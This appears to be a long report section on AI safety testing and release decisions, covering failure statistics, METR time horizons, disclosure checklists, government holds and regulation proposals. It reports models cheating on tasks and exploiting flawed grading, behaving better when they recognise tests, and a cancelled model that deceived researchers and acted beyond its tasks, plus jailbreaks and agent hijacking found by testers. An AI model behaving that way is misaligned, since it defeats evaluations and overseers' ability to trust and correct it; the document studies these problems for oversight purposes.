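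Small samples can miss problems. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs in AISI's July incident. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The formula also assumes that each run adds new information, but repeated runs of one task often don't. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. If 300 clean runs consist of six attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and the model behaves the same way on every attempt at a scenario, the tester has only 50 independent observations. The upper limit then rises from 1% to 6%, or 60,000 events in a million uses. With a fixed budget, testers who want to rule out a rare event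 usually learn more from new scenarios than from repeats.

The runs must also be representative of how people will use the model. Customers make requests that no tester thought of, and an attacker who finds one that works will use it again and again, so the average rate hardly matters to him. The tests can also overstate the rate of misconduct if testers choose scenarios that they expect to provoke it. The formula also treats all bad events alike, though 10,000 rude replies may do less harm than one usable plan for a weapon.

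### Models that recognise tests

A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it detected the test. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. More runs don't solve this, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

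*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same statement barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

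The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it guess. But other results in the same post support the same conclusion. Across a set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, which on its own would make Fable 5.2 seem three times as honest. On an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, however, Fable 5.2 did exploit them, and peralice's overall impression was that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

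Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models by applying interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

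At least one outside tester has largely given up on a test because a Claude model so often recognised when it was being tested. The tester told Anthropic that it did not expect to learn much about whether the model was well aligned, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026).

Conduct tests seem especially easy for models to recognise. In a study that METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI investigators to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. This suggests that institutes should also look for misconduct in the records of their capability tests, where there may be fewer signs that anyone is judging a model's behaviour.

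### METR's time horizons

Rapid progress makes all of these errors worse, because a test can become too easy within months. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model usually works several times faster than the person. To estimate the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

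*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

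According to the same update, these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that its previous tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The uncertainty had become wide by March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

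The trend is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters for any rule that takes effect at a fixed horizon, such as 40 hours, because the model's true horizon could be above or below it.

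Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

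Models also do worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Testing institutes therefore can't yet rely on AI to invent the harder tests they need. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

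Some critics think benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolations, but METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The objection applies less to hacking, because an intruder's task, like a benchmark task, has a clear test of success, and the intruder can choose a target that suits the model.

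The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap". According to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in use, and benchmarks may be out of date, contaminated or aimed at the wrong thing. AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that many safeguards are improving but that current risk management methods "remain fallible". The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may allow preventable harm if they wait for firm evidence.

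### A checklist for test reports

Readers can't repeat most of an institute's tests, so they have to judge its work by what it discloses. A competent report should cover the following points, even if it has to keep the test questions secret.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Version and access | Which version the testers had, which safeguards were on, whether they could see its reasoning or retrain it, and how it differs from the released product |
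| Hours and computing | Days of access, staff hours, number of runs and the computing limit for each run |
| Elicitation | What tools and instructions testers used, how long they spent improving them, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped |
| Baselines | How people, older models or an internet search did on the same tasks, and whether the human times are measurements or estimates |
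| Uncertainty | Ranges as well as single figures, the number of distinct scenarios, and the upper limit that any clean result allows |
| Validity | Checks for cheating, leaked questions and awareness of the test |
| Known gaps | Threats that nobody tested, planned tests that did not happen, and changes that would require a new test |
| Independence | Who paid, who could delay or veto publication, and what they removed |

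AISI's report on Mythos Preview does well on several of these points, but the result is less certain than it looks from the headline, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are good models for disclosing access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the outset that they relied solely on the company's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Readers can see at once that the review checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not run new tests on its models.

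Two weeks later METR had much better access but less freedom to publish what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. The table is honest and useful, but outsiders still have to take much of the argument on trust. A full set of disclosures can show that a piece of evidence is weak, so readers should not treat the checklist as a score.

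### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

A clean test result can give false comfort, which is a good reason not to treat a test as a certificate of safety. It is a much weaker reason to think testing is worse than useless, because any fault a tester finds is real, however many others remain.

Developers have described several such cases. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

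In the same announcement, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in its policies or classifiers. That month, Anthropic published a similar account of its work with both institutes. The institutes had found several ways around its safeguards, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its system instead of patching that one jailbreak.

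These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies had reason to present the partnerships as a success. But they also had to admit to embarrassing faults and, with ChatGPT Agent, to misjudging how serious the faults were. The cases are mostly about safeguards and security, where a tester can demonstrate the problem and check the repair. It is harder to confirm that a bad habit in a model's behaviour has been fixed, since a model that passes the second test may only have learned to recognise the test. The cases show that testing can work, but not how often, because neither company counted the faults that the institutes missed and other people found later.

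## Deciding whether a model may be released

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day because the flaws were specific. When a test finds a problem that can't be repaired quickly, the developer nearly always decides whether to release the model anyway in Britain and the United States. The table lists the possible responses to a test, from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Who decides | Usual evidence | Appeal |
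|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The institute decides what to say, and the developer what to do | A fault that testers can demonstrate | None needed, since the developer can ignore the advice |
| Published report | The institute, though a developer may have a right to redact | Finished test results | Comments on a draft, or a public reply |
| Release with conditions | Usually the developer | High scores on capability tests, and tests of the safeguards | Negotiation |
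| Temporary hold | Usually the developer | A worrying or unfinished test | Negotiation, or a court if a law provides for it |
| Licence required in advance | A regulator | Evidence that the developer must submit | Review by the regulator, then a court, where the law allows |
| Withdrawal after release | The developer, or a government with the legal power | A new fault or an incident | Often weak when the government cites national security |

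### Advice, reports and conditions

Private advice works best when the fix is cheap and the developer agrees that there is a problem. A published report adds pressure from customers and investors, but only if it comes out in time. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and published the results on 28 September. OpenAI may have known about the results earlier, but its customers could use the model for 25 days before they could read about the attacks it had attempted in simulation.

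Astra is also an example of release with conditions. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own safety rules. OpenAI expanded its safety tests, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and later confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

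The company released the model anyway, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, OpenAI also said it was monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

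Unlike a long hold, these conditions let most customers use the model while limiting its riskiest features to a few people. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and chose the conditions. A hospital that wanted the restricted features for defence, or a member of the public who thought the conditions too loose, could complain only to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

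Later that month, OpenAI made a different choice about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled it. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. It was supposed to handle more complex work with less human help. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal, the source of both accounts, that the model fell short of the company's standards.

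The two decisions are consistent. A developer can manage a model's dangerous skill by choosing who may use the model, because the main worry is a malicious customer. Choosing customers helps much less with a model that deceives the people it works for, since it would deceive honest customers too. Conditions on release therefore address dangers found in capability tests better than those found in conduct tests.

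The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes cancel a launch for safety reasons without a government order, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens, because outsiders seldom hear about models that fell short of a company's standards and were sold anyway. Cancelling was also fairly easy for OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within the previous month. A company with one product and little cash would find the same decision harder. Cancelling a launch also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

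### China's registration system

In China, a company needs the government's agreement before it launches a chatbot for the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply this rule to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is officially a filing but works much like a licence in practice. The regulator's provincial office reviews the provider's assessment and passes it to the national office.

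China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document in February 2024. The provider can do the work itself or hire someone else. It prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, then draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A version of the document became a national standard in November 2025.

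These are clear pass marks, which the American and British systems lack, but most of them concern the service's output. The 31 risks start with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The 2024 document mentions weapons, malware and self-replicating AI only as longer-term concerns, so a model could pass the content tests and still be very good at hacking.

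The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer that offers its model for download only outside China seems to be exempt, so registration does little to reduce the risk that the British and American institutes examined in Kimi K3.

China's experience with advance permission weighs against the claim that any licence would ruin the industry. The regulator reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and Chinese developers have since produced the best open models. A licence based on hacking or biology tests might take longer to grant, because those tests need scarcer experts and have less obvious pass marks. Chinese administrative law allows a company that is refused to ask for a review or sue, but a company that will need the same regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to revise its application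 and try again instead.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States does not require a licence for AI models, but in June 2026 the government banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic then had to cut off access for everyone. The Congressional Research Service loosely describes the administration as having required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

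Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same underlying model, on 9 June. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

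The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from other models.

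The government still had an argument for acting quickly. A weakness discovered within three days of launch might have been the first of many, and a broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would have exposed the abilities Anthropic had restricted to Mythos 5's users. Officials could not have known on the first day how narrow this jailbreak was. That argument supports a hold of a few days better than one of two and a half weeks. It also doesn't explain why the letter left out the details, which Anthropic needed to fix the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the order may have followed a failed negotiation.

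On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case for the suspension looks weaker, because CAISI fully endorsed even the old safeguards' strength.

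Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the announcement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing.

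Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. Bove also notes that the company had federal contracts and had just filed to sell shares to the public, and a long dispute could have hurt both. Its agreement to the terms is therefore weak evidence that it accepted the government's reasoning.

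Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed measure. But the first criterion is also the basis of Anthropic's defence in the Amazon case, so a government should have outsiders check the scale before adopting it.

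Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. This ability would be useful for a model like Fable 5, but not for an open model that people have already downloaded.

### A rule for deciding when to hold

Much of the June dispute was about quantities that neither side stated. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model leads to serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that a hold would prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay. A hold is worthwhile when

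*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the harm would cost $20 billion, a 30-day hold would prevent a quarter of it on average, and the delay would cost the developer and its customers $100 million.

| Probability of serious harm | Average harm prevented | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $100 million | Release |
| 2% | $100 million | $100 million | Evenly balanced |
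| 5% | $250 million | $100 million | Hold |

The decision changes from release to hold when the probability of harm rises above 2%, which is *C* divided by *H* × *r*. A test is worth waiting for if its result could move the probability across that threshold. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has a certain flaw, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing the harm. The overall probability of harm is 3%, so the developer should hold the model. Now suppose a test detects 70% of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 12% and the probability of harm to 1.2%, so the developer can release the model. A bad result raises them to about 86% and 8.6%, so the hold continues.

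People often forget about *r*, the share of the harm that a hold would prevent. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, a hold might prevent only 5% of the harm, and the threshold for a hold rises from 2% to 10%. In effect, Anthropic argued that *r* was close to zero for the Amazon jailbreak, because attackers could get the same help from other models. *r* may be higher for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can prevent the harm after an open model is released. Holds also become less useful as they go on. Testers might find most of the faults they will find in the first two weeks, while each extra day of delay is about as burdensome as the last.

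The rule also helps explain why it matters who decides. A developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it expects to bear a tenth of the harm but all of the loss from a delay, its own threshold is 20%. It would then release a model with a 5% probability of disaster, even though the public would be better off if the model were held back. Officials have the opposite bias, because people will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay. A sensible system would therefore make both sides write down their estimates before either knows the test result.

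The formula's weak point is *p*, the probability of harm. Experts may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred if the harm has never happened, and the formula cannot resolve that disagreement. It can still show how high the probability must be to justify a hold. In the first example, an official who wants a hold has to argue that the probability is above 2%, which is more useful than arguing about whether the model is "safe".

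### Three American proposals

Lawmakers and developers have proposed several ways to give such decisions a legal basis. Senator Warner's bills address access, and the FRONTIER Act in the House provides for emergency orders. Three other proposals would give the federal government a say in what developers may do.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What the government could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
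| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Release by a developer that has not taken part in federal testing | Sent to committee on 29 September 2025, with no later action listed in June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | Release of certain models judged unsafe | No public text in mid-September 2026, and talks stalled by the end of that month |
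| Dario Amodei's plan | Federal government | Risky training | Outlined in November 2026 as an idea for legislation |

Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate with a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including open ones. The developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over whatever the department asked for, such as the model's weights, code and training data. A developer that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's first bill.

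The bill would punish developers for refusing to take part. Unlike under a licensing system, a developer that cooperated fully and got terrible results could apparently still release its model. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards or licensing. It would also have to prepare options for extreme cases, up to nationalising AI systems. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Like Warner's bills, S. 2938 will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

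The Senate draft would go further by letting the government act on a bad test result. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws.

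A right to go to court improves on what Anthropic had in June, but an ordinary lawsuit can take a year or more, by which time the model would be obsolete. To be useful, the appeal would need a deadline of perhaps two or three weeks and judges who could see secret evidence. Everett and Gold quote Cruz as saying any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the short session between the November elections and the new Congress.

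Amodei set out the third proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

This plan would take effect earlier than the other two. S. 2938 defines deployment as releasing a model, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally for months without breaking the ban on deployment. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, also concentrates on release. If the main danger is that models will speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise, a rule about release comes too late. But a model still in training is harder to judge, because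 testers would have to estimate the dangers of an unfinished system.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups, so costly rules may protect them from competition. Amodei's company would also help shape any standard through its expertise.

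But a company can be right about the danger even if it benefits from the rule it supports. It is more useful to ask whom each part of the plan would hurt. A 60-to-90-day wait would hurt the developers with the strongest models most, because it would give their rivals time to catch up. Sacks's charge fits mandatory assessments better, since they cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying for the tests itself. And if a company's support counted against any rule, developers could discredit a good law by endorsing it.

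Some campaigners distrust the companies as much as Sacks does but draw the opposite conclusion. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed, which puts them at odds with the Senate draft. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

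The letter responds well to one version of the capture argument, that regulation means rules written by Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less convincing on how the government would learn enough to write its own rules. CAISI is small and depends on developers for access, computing and often advice. A regulator in that position can end up copying the industry's standards without any bad intent. Giving the government the final decision would do little to prevent capture unless Congress also paid for enough independent experts.

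### How far the comparison with drug approval goes

Supporters of a licence often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug in the US until the FDA has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. Most of that evidence comes from trials the company paid for. Since 1962 the law has put the burden of proof on the company, and this rule would work fairly well for AI. A developer that must prove its case has a reason to run good tests, whereas under a voluntary scheme it may benefit from not looking too hard for problems.

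An AI safety institute could also use the FDA's intermediate options. The FDA can approve a drug but restrict who may prescribe or dispense it, much as OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking features. It can require further studies after approval, and it can withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous. When it rejects a drug, it gives the company its reasons, and the company can dispute them or submit more evidence.

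The comparison with drug trials is weaker on what a trial measures. A cancer trial may measure how long patients live, and doctors broadly agree that living longer is good, but there is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose model. An uplift study is probably the nearest thing to a controlled trial, but it covers only one kind of misuse, and a good result in virology reveals little about hacking. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which can change the result, and this problem does not arise with a drug.

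The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. Doctors can prescribe it for others, but the number of plausible uses is limited. People use the same AI model to write poems, run companies' computer systems and ask about chest pain. A regulator could approve it for a list of uses, but the developer could not easily enforce the list. Most of a drug's side effects harm the person who took it, usually after a doctor explained the risk, while an AI-assisted attack can harm people who never used the model.

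Speed is another difficulty. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost sevenfold in ten months, so an AI regulator working at the FDA's pace would approve models that were already outdated. Developers also change their models after launch, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades.

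In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others, and many companies may build, adapt and deploy the same model.

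Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation permanently. They argue that lessons from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods could help governments overcome some of its problems. Events since 2024 partly support this view. Testers have better hacking simulations and have started to agree on methods for uplift studies, but models have also become better at recognising tests. A government that wanted to start now could require approval for one hazard at a time. For instance, it might let a developer release a model with expert-level hacking ability only after outside testers had spent a fixed number of hours trying to break its safeguards. That would leave most of a model's uses unregulated and give the regulator something it could measure.

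### What to publish

Whoever makes the decision must also choose how much to reveal. The American testing framework was still secret in October 2026, and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research.

Security is a serious reason to keep some things secret. A report that explains how a model completed an attack may help someone repeat it, and developers can train their models on published test questions. Developers may also tell testers more if they expect it to stay confidential. Now that AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, a finding could change a company's value by billions of dollars, so a leak could let insiders profit and a mistake could hurt investors.

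Those reasons do not justify keeping the rules themselves secret. Hiding the standard for a decision makes it hard to tell a careful decision from a favour or a punishment. The order Anthropic received in June gave no specific reasons, so other developers could not learn from it what would get their own models suspended. When the commerce secretary later announced that the government had approved Fable 5, nobody outside could check what it had passed. The signatories of the ARI letter complained that voters and their representatives know too little about the models' abilities. Secrecy also hides weak testing, because outside scientists can't point out that a sample was too small if they don't know its size.

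Other fields handle the same conflict by publishing the decision without the dangerous details, or by delaying publication. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The FDA publishes reviews of the drugs it approves while protecting trade secrets. For decades it generally kept its rejection letters private, which let companies describe the reasons for a rejection in their own way, but it began releasing the letters in 2025.

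An AI institute could similarly publish, on the day of a decision, the model's version, the hazards it tested, the standard it applied, the result and any conditions. It would keep test questions, working jailbreaks and intelligence about particular enemies secret, but a few legislators and independent experts with security clearance could inspect them. If a fault needed fixing before the details were published, the institute would issue a short notice giving the date of a fuller report. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but an official outside the testing team would rule on the redactions, and the report would state how much was left out and why.

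## Making vetting compatible with innovation

A developer may hesitate to volunteer for vetting because the findings may be published, but also because testing takes up staff and time before launch and gives more people access to the company's secrets. An institute that relies on voluntary participation must keep these burdens smaller than the benefits to the developer. A government that can compel testing should also limit them, because they fall partly on customers and small companies.

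### What vetting costs and who pays

| Cost | How it arises | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer holds back a finished model while testers work | The developer, and customers who are waiting for the model |
| Staff time | Engineers set up access, answer questions and apply for security clearances | The developer, with the heaviest burden on small ones |
| Exposure of secrets | More people and computers hold the model's weights, methods or launch plans | The developer, and the public if a thief gets a dangerous model |
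| Advantage to untested rivals | A competitor that skips the tests launches first | Only the companies that take part |

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to prepare for Executive Order 14409 by planning for up to 30 days of government access, obtaining clearances for staff and preparing ways to protect intellectual property during the review. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

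METR estimates that the time horizons of the best models double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, so they grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a hold of *d* days. For the 45 days in Senator Warner's second bill, the factor is 1.33. If a new model matched the best with a time horizon of 27 hours when its developer finished it, the best models would reach about 36 hours by the time it went on sale. Time horizons would grow by 9% in 14 days, 21% in 30 days and 76% in 90.

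These figures probably overstate the commercial damage. A developer needs some of that time anyway for its own tests and launch preparations, and it can keep working on the next model during the hold. If rivals face the same hold, everyone launches later but in the same order.

### Why rivals make developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to explain why a developer might cut safety when its rivals do. In it, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity")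 measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

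*s* = μ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams settle on *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on *s* = 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. One team can do almost nothing about this alone. If one of the five returned to complete safety, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to less than 0.01%, and the chance of disaster would stay at about 80%. A rule requiring complete safety from all five would remove the danger and leave each team's chance of winning at 20%. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.2, so a company might sincerely want such a rule even though it would never adopt it alone.

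The result holds only if cutting safety brings a real gain in speed, coming first is worth much more than coming second, the rule binds every serious competitor, and somebody can check compliance. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different race model in which the risk falls only on the player who behaves unsafely, which gives that player a selfish reason to be careful. Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since a bad accident would hurt the company responsible more than its rivals, but the harm would not be limited to that company.

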